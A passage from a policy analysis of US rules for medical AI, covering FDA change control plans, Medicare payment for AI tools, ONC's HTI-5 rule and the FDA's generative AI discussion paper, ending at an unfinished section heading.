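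The statute covers many kinds of devices. For AI, the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and published the current version (2025) the following August. Both versions call for a plan with the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance covers all three routes to market.

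The plan begins by describing the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test, such as retraining to reduce false alarms or making the software work with a new scanner. The developer also says how often it expects to update, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency will consider plans for models that update automatically, but it suggests that developers set firm limits on how far those models can change.

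The modification protocol comes next and sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The developer has to set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people building the model. If a new version fails and the developer cannot resolve the failure, the developer must record the result and not release that version.

The third part, an impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together, because two updates that are harmless separately may interact.

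A plan is binding once the FDA authorizes it. A company that departs from its plan will generally be selling a device that is legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. But the agency does not normally check each update made under a plan. If the company later applies for something else, it must summarize its updates, and the FDA does not intend to review them again. The agency trusts the company, as it would have under Pre-Cert, but only for listed changes that pass agreed tests.

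Congress also limited how competitors can use these changes in the 510(k) system. If the predicate device has a plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized. It can use a version updated under the plan only if the FDA has since cleared that version in a new submission.

Only about 10 percent of new AI clearances included one of these plans by 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, citing Innolitics. The plans require developers to predict how they will improve a product, which is easier for a mature product than for a new one. The Bipartisan Policy Center still saw "limited ability to update models or expand indications without new submissions".

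### A worked example

The FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical program for intensive care units that resembles the sepsis alarm. The program reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The FDA left the numbers blank, so the numbers used here are invented.

Suppose the program gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and sounds an alarm at 60. In tests, it catches 90 percent of patients who become unstable (its sensitivity), but it also sounds for 20 percent of patients who are fine. The developer's authorized plan lists two changes, retraining the model on data from more hospitals and raising the alarm threshold. To pass, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below the original 90 percent.

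The developer retrains the model, raises the threshold to 65 and tests the new version on 20,000 patients, of whom 4,000 became unstable.

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable patients caught, of 4,000 | 3,600 (90%) | 3,570 (89.25%) |
| False alarms, of 16,000 stable patients | 3,200 (20%) | 1,920 (12%) |

With 4,000 unstable patients, the margin of error on the new sensitivity is about one percentage point, so the true figure is unlikely to be below 88.3 percent. That is above the 88 percent limit, so the new version passes. The developer can release it without a new submission, provided the developer documents the change, updates the label and tells users.

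Whether a version passes depends on the size of the test as well as the result. If only 400 of the patients had become unstable and the program had caught 357 of them, sensitivity would again be 89.25 percent. But the margin of error would be about three points, and the true figure could be as low as 86.2 percent, so the version would fail and the developer could not release it under the plan.

Other changes would send the developer back to the FDA:

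- The developer finds that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan did not cover that claim or the methods for testing it, so the developer needs a new submission. This case is in the FDA's own example.
- The developer makes the planned changes but uses a different method from the one in the protocol to decide which test patients were really unstable. In a similar case involving ventilator software, the FDA said a new submission would be necessary even though the plan listed the change itself.
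- The developer wants to use the program on children, when the FDA authorized it only for adults. That goes beyond the intended population and needs a new submission.
- The plan lists retraining but not the threshold. The developer must then judge the new threshold under the ordinary rules. It would almost certainly need a submission, because a higher threshold means accepting more missed patients in return for fewer false alarms.

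The guidance also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, a device could lose two percentage points of sensitivity with every update and still pass each time. After five updates, an alarm that once caught 90 percent of unstable patients might catch only 80 percent.

### Two meanings of "rolling review"

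"Rolling review" can refer to two quite different practices, and the reported description of Cassidy's draft does not make clear which one he means.

One is to accept an application in parts. For some drugs, the FDA starts reviewing finished sections while the company completes the rest. Device makers can do the same with a modular application for premarket approval, and one of the modules can be a change control plan. The company still gets a single decision on one version of the product. This can shorten the wait for a first sale, but it doesn't help when a model needs retraining a year later. Few AI developers seek premarket approval, so it would also have little effect on most of them unless Congress or the FDA extended it to 510(k)s.

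The other practice is reviewing successive versions of a product already on the market, which the FDA now does one submission at a time. It has some quicker procedures, such as the "real-time" supplement, in which the agency and the company settle a minor change in a meeting or similar forum. In a more continuous process, the FDA could review each version or a steady flow of performance data. Congress would have to decide whether a company could release an update while the review was under way. If so, patients would get improvements sooner but would also be exposed to mistakes the FDA had not yet found.

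A change control plan is neither of these, because the FDA reviews it once, before the updates exist.

### What the evidence on AI devices can show

Whether the FDA should review updates more lightly depends partly on how well its current reviews work. Most of the evidence comes from the agency's public records, which contain more information about paperwork than about patients.

Siontis and colleagues studied the evidence behind all 903 devices on the FDA's AI list as of August 2024. RAPS (2025), a news service for regulatory professionals, reported that 664 of them, or 73.5 percent, were purely software. A study like Siontis's can show only what companies disclosed when they applied. Some devices may work well despite little published evidence, and a good study doesn't guarantee that a device will work in a hospital with different patients.

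The FDA had authorized 1,016 AI devices by December 2024. For 158 of them, public records gave no detail about the AI, and for another 291 they described it only in general terms, with nothing about the algorithm. These gaps make it hard for outsiders to judge the FDA's reviews, although the agency's staff may have seen much more than it published.

Recalls and injury reports also have gaps, though they seem a more direct test. If a program and a radiologist both miss a stroke, the hospital may blame the radiologist. The FDA recognizes the problem, since it asks developers in its guidance how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. A recall shows that someone found a fault, so a company that monitors its product closely may have more recalls than a careless competitor.

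Recall data also can't easily show whether the 510(k) route is too lenient. Only 26 of the 903 devices in the Siontis study reached the market by another route. If one in twenty devices were recalled, those 26 would produce one or two recalls, too few for a useful comparison. The devices also differ in risk, which is why they took different routes.

Better evidence would have to come from hospitals, but most companies have no duty to collect it. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that monitoring an AI device after release is generally voluntary unless a specific event, such as an FDA order or a reportable adverse event, triggers a requirement.

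## 2018 to 2026: how Medicare pays for AI tools, and why developers want a new route

Medicare decides whether to pay for an AI tool under a different law from the one that governs FDA clearance. Congress may not have authorized Medicare to cover a device that the FDA considers safe and effective, or a hospital may have to fund the device out of a payment it already receives.

### From clearance to a payment rate

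After FDA clearance, a tool needs a benefit category, a billing code, coverage and a payment rate. The fullest public account of this process is *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

The Medicare statute lists broad types of care, called benefit categories, such as hospital outpatient services, diagnostic tests and durable medical equipment. Software is not a category, but Medicare can cover a program that analyzes scans because the program is part of a listed service. In 2024 traditional Medicare generally did not cover apps that patients use as treatment, such as Parallel, which delivers behavioral therapy for irritable bowel syndrome. MedPAC explained that these apps did not fit the definition of medical equipment and that the statute had no separate category for them. Medicare Advantage plans could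 offer them as an extra benefit. Since January 2025 Medicare has paid for some FDA-cleared mental health apps when a clinician supplies them as part of treatment.

Medicare's claims system identifies services by five-digit codes. The American Medical Association issues most of the codes for doctors' services, and CMS issues others, mainly for supplies and drugs. Medicare has no straightforward way to pay separately for a tool that lacks its own code.

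Coverage means Medicare accepts the service as "reasonable and necessary" for treating or diagnosing patients. Often nobody makes a formal decision, because the service already has a code or belongs to a larger bundle. CMS can make a formal decision for the whole country, but its regional contractors make most of them, so Medicare may cover a service in one region and refuse it in another. Medicare does not have to consider whether a new tool works better than the alternatives, and it has no explicit authority to consider whether the benefit justifies the cost.

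The payment rate depends on where the patient receives care, and the differences are large.

### What Medicare pays, and where

Cleerly is a program that measures plaque in the heart's arteries from CT images. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route. Medicare began paying hospitals for its outpatient use in 2022, under a temporary code, and by 2024 the rate was $950 per use. In 2026 coronary plaque assessment has a new code, 75577, and a rate of $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025).

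The extra 50 cents comes from how CMS prices unfamiliar services. Medicare sorts hospital outpatient services into groups called ambulatory payment classifications (APCs) and pays one rate for each group. If CMS has too few claims to know what a new service costs, it can temporarily put the service in a "new technology" APC, which is a price band. Plaque assessment is in the band from $901 to $1,000, and Medicare pays the midpoint, $950.50. Once hospitals have submitted enough claims, CMS moves the service to an ordinary APC with others that cost about the same.

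In 2024 Cleerly had no national rate in doctors' offices. Medicare's contractors set the amount, generally case by case. HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the same arteries, had been in that position until 2023, five years after Medicare began paying hospitals for it. MedPAC compared the rates for these and other tools:

| Tool | What it does | Hospital outpatient payment | 2024 hospital rate | 2024 office rate |
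|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow | Estimates blood flow in heart arteries | Separate since 2018 | $997 | $903 |
| LumineticsCore | Checks images of the retina for disease | Began in 2018, separate since 2021 | $58 | $41 |
| Cleerly | Measures plaque in heart arteries | Separate since 2022 | $950 | Set by contractors |
| EchoGo Heart Failure | Looks for heart failure on ultrasound | Separate since 2024 | $285 | No code |

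Whether Medicare pays separately for a tool matters as much as the rate it pays. From 2018 to 2020, a hospital that used LumineticsCore during a visit for some other payable service got nothing extra, because Medicare treated the eye test as part of that service. Hospitals also had to absorb the cost of LiverMultiScan, which analyzes MRI images of the liver, when they used it along with the MRI itself. CMS changed its policy in 2023, and in 2024 Medicare paid hospitals a separate $950 for that use.

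For admitted patients, Medicare pays the hospital a fixed amount for the whole stay, and the hospital buys any software out of that. Medicare also pays a temporary add-on for new technology, but only if the stay costs the hospital more than the standard payment. BriefCase-Triage, which flags abnormalities on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, qualifies for at most $137.53 per case in fiscal 2027, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. That is 65 percent of the tool's average cost, which implies a cost of about $212 and leaves the hospital to cover about $74. The American College of Radiology put the expected increase in payments for cases with new medical technology of every kind, not only AI, at about $779 million in fiscal 2027.

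CMS has also made the add-on harder to get. A company normally has to show that its product is new, expensive and a substantial clinical improvement. Until the 2027 rule, a product with a special FDA designation had to meet only the cost requirement. The California Hospital Association's *Summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH Final Rule* (2026) reports that CMS has ended this alternative. CMS had been concerned that it was not evaluating such products closely enough.

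### How often doctors and hospitals bill for AI

MedPAC found that use of the medical software Medicare covered was still "relatively low" as of 2022. That finding predates the 2023 change in policy and several of the codes in the table. It also can't measure the total use of AI in hospitals, since a tool that Medicare bundles into another payment may not appear in the claims.

Developers blame low use on unpredictable payment, which is probably part of the explanation. But HeartFlow had been earning a separate hospital payment for four years by then. A hospital also has to trust the software, connect it to its scanners and persuade its doctors to change how they work.

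### The Health Tech Investment Act

Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Marsha Blackburn introduced the *Health Tech Investment Act* (S. 1399) on April 9, 2025. Placement in the new technology class is now temporary and at CMS's discretion, but under the bill, developers of AI tools could rely on it for years.

The bill covers an "algorithm-based healthcare service", meaning one delivered through a device the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must use AI, machine learning or similar software to produce clinical outputs or conclusions that a physician or other practitioner can use to screen for, detect, diagnose or treat a patient's condition. The health secretary could add similar services. Decision support exempt from FDA review would not qualify on its own, nor would a note-taking tool.

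Under the bill, CMS would assign a qualifying service to a new technology class based on costs the manufacturer submits, including invoice or subscription prices, clinical staff and overhead. CMS could adjust the class "as necessary", but it could not move the service out until it had adequate claims data and the service had received at least five years of payment.

The bill has no formula for the permanent rate. After the transition, CMS would move the service to another class, presumably by its usual method of grouping services by their cost, as estimated from hospitals' claims. The five years are therefore a minimum, and a tool that hospitals seldom used could stay in the temporary class much longer.

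Another provision covers software that analyzes a scan the hospital was already taking. To enter a new technology class, a service has to be a distinct procedure "with a beginning, middle, and end", and CMS could decide that the analysis is just part of the scan. The bill would have CMS treat such analyses as distinct if they require additional resources. It would also write the 2023 policy on separate payment into law, so a later administration could not reverse it by regulation.

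The bill applies only to hospital outpatient services, although AuntMinnie's *Senators introduce medical AI reimbursement bill* described it as assigning all FDA-approved AI devices to the new class. If a hospital runs stroke-detection software on a patient and then admits that patient, the fixed payment for the stay generally covers the software, and the bill would not change that.

Supporters also argue that the bill would help rural patients. Medical Economics' *New senate bill would create Medicare payment pathway for AI-enabled devices* quoted a research nurse at Sanford Health in South Dakota who expected the bill to give hospitals and physician offices certainty. But the bill does not change the fee schedule for physician offices. Medicare also pays the smallest rural hospitals, known as critical access hospitals, based on their own costs rather than by outpatient class. Larger rural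 hospitals could benefit if they can afford the software and the staff to run it.

Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and a doctor, introduced the House version, H.R. 6197, on November 20, 2025. DOTmed listed three Democrats and two other Republicans as joining him. Neither bill appears to have left committee. LegisTrack's *Health Tech Investment Act* lists the House version as in committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 1399 (119th) Bill Overview* lists S. 1399 as with the Senate Finance Committee. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

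### What CMS has done on its own

In its outpatient rule for 2026, CMS asked for ideas about how to pay for software, according to the *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary* (2025) from HFMA, the association of health care finance managers. CMS followed with a proposal on July 2, 2026, as part of the rule for 2027.

The proposal would create a category called Software as a Medical Service, covering software that analyzes patient data to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, published by Becker's, reported that the proposal listed 36 codes. CMS would move 21 of these from ordinary classes into new technology classes, and would mark claims for the whole category to track them. The examples included software that estimates coronary blood flow from CT scans, as HeartFlow's does.

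CMS explained that its outpatient method measures physical resources such as supplies, equipment and staff time, so it works poorly for a product whose value lies in an algorithm. The agency called the policy interim, and the new classes would pay roughly what the same services earned in 2026. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) described this as a "holding pen". Hospitals would get some stability but no five-year guarantee, and the rates would not depend on manufacturers' figures.

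The proposal could also cost some patients money. CMS wanted to move ten codes for algorithmic analysis of laboratory data, such as a second computer reading of a genetic sequence, out of the laboratory fee schedule. Patients owe no copay under that schedule but usually owe one for outpatient services.

CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 4 (Halleman, 2026, *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027*). According to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), Medicare recognized software as a medical service in a payment rule that month, but officials are still working out how to value some of the services and are asking the industry for advice.

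The agency's other approach is to stop pricing the software. CMS (2025) announced that its ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) would begin in July 2026 and provide a way to pay for technology-supported care, which had lacked one. The voluntary, ten-year model covers musculoskeletal conditions, behavioral health conditions, and two groups of heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one at an earlier stage than the other.

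Under ACCESS, a company that uses AI to follow patients' blood pressure at home and suggest changes to their medication enrolls in Medicare as a provider, and patients in traditional Medicare sign up with it. The company receives monthly payments for each patient, but CMS holds back half of the annual amount until the end of the year. It gets full payment if a large enough share of its patients meet their targets, even if some don't improve. Healthcare Innovation's *CMS to Test 'Outcome-Aligned Payments' for Tech-Supported Care* notes that payment usually falls after the first year and includes a fixed adjustment for some rural patients. The patient's own doctor can bill separately for reviewing updates and coordinating care, and CMS plans to publish each organization's results (CMS (2025)).

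The company earns the same whether its software runs ten times a month or a thousand. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office that runs the model, told the American Medical Association that the aim was to move beyond asking "how much should a technology be paid for" (*New voluntary CMS pay model encourages use of health tech*).

In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. Bettelheim reported that it proposes outcome-based payment for managing chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. The administration also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and work with states on similar tests in Medicaid. The roadmap's standard for AI is "better than today", meaning better than the care patients now get rather than free of error. The roadmap does not itself create a payment.

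### The dispute over a guaranteed pathway

The best argument for guaranteeing payment for a fixed period is that it would let claims data accumulate. CMS wants that data before it sets a lasting rate, but hospitals produce few claims for a tool if they can't predict what Medicare will pay. AuntMinnie's *Support builds for medical AI reimbursement bill* quotes a June 10, 2025, letter in which supporters of S. 1399 made the point about predictability. The argument would apply equally to any reimbursement pathway in Cassidy's draft.

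There is some evidence that good programs stall for lack of money. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report from a nonprofit institute that evaluates health technology, describes a blood pressure program at Mass General Brigham in which algorithms guided treatment and pharmacists supervised. The program had promising results but was hard to expand, partly because it had no lasting source of payment. The Bipartisan Policy Center has found that health systems prioritize AI for administrative work because the financial return is more reliable. Medicare may therefore be encouraging hospitals to choose software that improves their billing over software that finds disease.

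Payment alone may not be enough, though. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organizations with contracts that let them share in the savings from keeping patients healthy. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common, high-priority chronic condition, and the adopters used it alongside traditional care rather than in place of it.

MedPAC's stressed objection was cost. A hospital has a reason to look for cheaper software when Medicare pays one amount for a scan and everything that goes with it, because the hospital keeps any savings. If Medicare pays for the software separately, the hospital has much less reason to bargain. S. 1399 would weaken that incentive further by basing the rate on the manufacturer's own figures, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 6197 (119th) Bill Overview* identifies trust in those figures as a likely point of dispute. A company could raise Medicare's rate by raising its invoice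 price. CMS could partly counter this by adjusting the class, but the bill does not require an audit or set a ceiling.

Supporters can reply that the outpatient system is budget-neutral. If CMS raises rates for AI, it lowers them slightly for other services, so total spending need not rise. But this offsets only the change in rates, and Medicare still pays more if hospitals bill for more services. The lower rates for other services also mean that hospitals without AI would help pay for those that have it. Patients would pay a share too, usually 20 percent. Someone without supplemental insurance would have owed about $199 for a HeartFlow analysis in 2024.

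A second objection is that Medicare would be paying before anyone had shown that the tools benefit patients. FDA clearance often involves no clinical trial, and S. 1399 would require no further evidence. CMS would gather claims data over five years, which the bill's supporters stress, as in Sidley's *Medicare Reimbursement Pathway for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Claims record how often hospitals used a tool and what it cost them, but not whether patients lived longer or avoided a needless procedure. The bill would thus commit Medicare to the kind of payment that CMS has just stopped making for inpatients, where it had relied on an FDA designation.

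The bill sets a payment rate but doesn't change the rule that care must be reasonable and necessary, so Medicare's contractors could still refuse to cover a tool with poor evidence. It is uncertain how often they would, because many services never get a formal coverage decision.

Under ACCESS, by contrast, an organization loses money if it fails to improve its patients' health. That may be why the government is willing to take more risk with the program. A companion FDA pilot, TEMPO, lets participants use certain digital devices that the FDA has not yet authorized, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA unveil a digital health pilot for chronic conditions*.

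The third objection is that paying for each use of software encourages overuse. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for unlimited use of a program, and Medicare pays the hospital $500 each time it is used. After 400 uses the hospital has covered the annual fee, and every further use brings in $500 at almost no extra cost. If the developer charges per use instead, it also benefits from more use. In its July proposal, CMS raised these "per-click" fees as a program integrity concern. PHTI reviewed what insurers pay and warned that paying for each use of clinical AI risks overuse unless the payment depends on value.

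A doctor still has to order the test, and cutting the fee has its own drawback. Participants in PHTI's workshop expected hospitals to respond to low rates by avoiding AI or using it only for patients for whom it is profitable. Paying for outcomes avoids this trade-off for blood pressure, which is easy to measure, but it is much harder to do for a diagnostic tool. A program that finds dangerous plaque helps the patient only if a doctor then prescribes the right treatment and the patient follows it, so Medicare would struggle to determine how much of the result was due to the software.

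PHTI's participants favored starting with rates high enough to encourage adoption, then lowering them as use grows, costs fall and evidence comes in. Congress could add such a schedule to S. 1399, along with a requirement to collect data on patient outcomes, and still give developers their five years. Lowering payments later would take some resolve. Vaidya (2026) reported in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* that CMS had planned to stop paying for remote patient monitoring by outside companies but postponed this until 2029 after an outcry from the virtual care industry.

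## December 2025 to October 2026: agencies loosen some rules and consult on others

While CMS worked on how to pay for AI, the FDA and ONC relaxed some of their rules on software that advises clinicians. Both agencies also asked the public what to do next.

ONC published a request for information on clinical AI on December 23, 2025, and took comments until February 23, 2026, according to The National Law Review. Officials presented the health department's findings on June 25. Respondents wanted a coordinated strategy and help with evaluating, implementing and governing AI tools, Olsen reported. Governance here means deciding which tools a hospital uses, who is responsible for each, and when to turn one off.

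Large hospitals often have committees for this work, while a small one may leave it to its IT staff. The findings were not binding. Four months after announcing them, the department ended a requirement that had given hospitals some of the facts they need for governance.

### The FDA's revised guidance on decision support

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Because Congress wrote the four conditions for exemption into the statute, the agency could change only how it interpreted them and what it chose to enforce.

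The 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that names the only suitable drug for a cancer patient no longer has to list unsuitable alternatives.

The software is still legally a device, because the FDA made this change through enforcement discretion. A future commissioner could reverse it by issuing new guidance, and a developer that had built its business on the policy would then need FDA clearance. Only Congress can give developers a lasting exemption. The policy also leaves the developer to judge, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate. That judgment is easy when all the guidelines agree, but guidelines conflict in much of medicine.

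Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA still applies the rest of the test, including whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The sepsis alarm would therefore probably remain a device. The FDA has granted only part of what the Clinical Decision Support Coalition asked for in its 2023 petition.

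It is hard to tell how many products have left FDA review as a result. A developer that decides it no longer needs clearance has no reason to tell the agency, so the FDA's public list of AI devices will not show the change.

### HTI-5 and the end of the AI model card

ONC proposed the HTI-5 rule in December 2025, under an executive order on deregulation. HHS said the rule would reduce the burden on developers, protect patients' access to their data and prepare for AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven more, leaving 19 unchanged. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, Drummond Group considered the change to the decision support criterion the most consequential of the seven revisions.

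The final rule of October 26, 2026 was much milder than the proposal. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. It also postponed its proposed changes to the information-blocking rules, which stop vendors and others from unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health data. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, called this a significant retreat from the overhaul ONC first proposed. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and delayed the changes to information blocking.

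ONC went ahead with eliminating AI model cards, which Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, listed among the rule's main effects. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a post on a health AI blog, gives the fullest account of what hospitals will lose. Since January 2025, developers of certified health records have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who paid for it, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers have also had to manage each tool's risks. Both duties end on December 28, 2026.

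ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. That is probably true, since a nurse answering a sepsis alert won't stop to read about training data. But most commenters on the proposal opposed this change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software. How often clinicians open a card during care is therefore a poor measure of its value.

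The office also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. HHS estimated that HTI-5 would save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to AI, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. That argument is less persuasive because those two don't cover the same products as ONC's requirements. Many decision support tools inside health records fall outside FDA review, and the FDA had widened that gap in January. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money to look for tools that may discriminate and to reduce the risk. A sepsis model that performs badly for every group may not violate it. A hospital checking for bias also needs to know whose data the developer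 used, which developers will no longer have to disclose.

Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* called the model card requirements narrow, but noted that they were among the few federal transparency rules for health care AI. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital system has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a rural hospital with only one realistic choice of vendor may have to accept whatever that vendor offers.

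ONC wants certification to focus on how programs exchange data. In the final rule, it described a future program built around FHIR, a standard that lets different programs request health data in a common format. The office intends to "move beyond read-only interactions", which would let outside software change a record as well as read it. An AI program could then update a medication list directly. Tom Keane, the head of ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". Certification no longer includes a requirement to explain predictive tools.

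### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices on August 18, 2026. Few of the AI devices it had already authorized generate text or images. A typical device that reads medical images does one job, such as looking for strokes. A generative device may accept almost any question, perform several tasks, and answer the same question differently on different days. It can also give false answers that sound true. MedTech Dive explained that these traits make it harder to know where a device's intended use ends and whether its performance is getting worse.

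There is little experience with regulated devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that none are on the market, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc uses a language model to talk with the patient, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions under a clinician's supervision. The clearance shows that a language model can be part of a medical device, but not that the FDA would let one make treatment decisions.

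The FDA says on its web page for the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it is not proposing policy and has not tried to settle whether the ideas would need new legal authority. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that many in the industry had expected draft guidance. The FDA's last effort of this kind began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later. Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could also be years away.

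### Two axes of risk

The FDA would rank each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts, from providing information, such as a heart attack risk score, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer, from limited to severe.

Two of the FDA's examples show why it wants both scales. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department only gives advice, but the person could die if it wrongly advises staying home. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts entirely alone, but a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic. A scale that measured only independence would rank the prescribing software above the chatbot.

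| What the software does | Independence | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives advice | Lower |
| Advises a patient with chest pain whether to seek emergency care | Gives advice | Higher |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Higher |

A product can also move along the scale of independence during use. A conversation that starts with general facts about chest pain may end with an instruction, so the FDA wants to judge realistic conversations from beginning to end. It thinks an instruction is still an instruction if the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor." The FDA would also count unnecessary referrals as harmful, so a developer could not make its chatbot safe by having it send everyone to the emergency department.

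The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but argued that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on them. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also warned against sharp boundaries. If a small difference in ranking meant a much heavier burden of proof, developers would design their products to avoid the heavier burden, whether or not this made the products safer. The 2022 decision support guidance similarly gave developers a reason to make their software's advice less specific.

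Covington also pointed out that the FDA did not explain how much evidence it would expect at each point on the grid, or how the grid relates to the three device classes in existing law. The Chamber wants those classes to keep determining which route a product takes to market, and the grid to inform only the evidence and safeguards. That is a sensible reading of the FDA's present powers, since the agency cannot replace a classification system written by Congress with a grid of its own.

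The grid also does not determine whether a product is a device, a question that Covington considers critically important for many developers.

The Chamber and the FDA disagree more directly about products for patients. The agency is considering whether to treat these as riskier than products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. The Chamber thinks the risk depends on what happens between the answer and any treatment. It contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that tells the patient to change a dose immediately. The distinction is useful, but it assumes that the appointment will take place, and a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may never make one.

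### Testing a device like a doctor

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the central idea of the FDA's paper is to borrow from the way medicine licenses doctors when assessing generative devices. Developers cannot test every question that people might ask a device, just as doctors cannot take an exam on every case they will meet.

The developer would first test the device on a large number of cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten abilities the FDA might want to test, depending on the device. They include recognizing an emergency, admitting uncertainty, calculating a dose from a patient's weight, and understanding people with different accents. The FDA would also want to know whether users can manipulate the device into acting outside its approved role. Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count as a failure.

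The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the device on past patients' data, or use "shadow deployment", in which the software works on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. It could also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's handling of real cases, or run a study that follows patients forward in time, though the FDA would not require such a study for every device. Where a question has no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

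The Chamber disliked the word "competency" and preferred tests of particular tasks, because a good overall score might suggest that a system has human-like ability. The objection is serious because software can do well on hard questions and fail on simple ones. An examiner can reasonably assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases will handle most easy ones, and the doctor's years of supervised training support that assumption. A broad exam could still be valuable if the FDA checked the individual results for dangerous weaknesses that a high average could conceal.

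The FDA would test the finished product, since a company's instructions and safeguards can greatly change how a model behaves. Many products will rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model built by another company. The FDA suggested that the developers of these models could voluntarily file confidential information about them, including where the training data came from and how the developers announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself. The FDA acknowledged that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asked what would make a voluntary file useful.

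### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. To monitor it, the developer could repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and check for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favors this exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is not neutral, since it sells services to companies seeking FDA clearance and proposed the same idea to the agency in 2024. Its point about testing only one version is still a good one, especially when a foundation model can change without any action by the device maker.

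How well the exchange would protect patients depends on how the monitoring works. Suppose a chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If clinicians review 200 randomly chosen conversations each month, they have about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the dangerous advice that month. On average, they would take ten months to find the first case, and by then the chatbot would have given about 500 dangerous answers.

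By comparison, a developer that ran 6,000 realistic test conversations before launch would have a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once, without endangering anyone. But the test would miss the problem if it didn't include the kind of conversation that triggers it. Automated monitoring could do better than random sampling by checking every conversation, and the FDA asked whether software could take on some of this work. That would require separate evidence that the monitoring software recognizes dangerous advice.

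The FDA is also considering a range of controls for updates, from having the company document a change in its own records to requiring advance permission. A predetermined change control plan could cover some changes, but a device maker can't easily describe an update that the foundation model's developer hasn't announced. The FDA therefore asked how device makers should detect such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A contract might require the developer to give notice, or to keep the old version available until the device maker has tested the new one.

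### Who answers for errors

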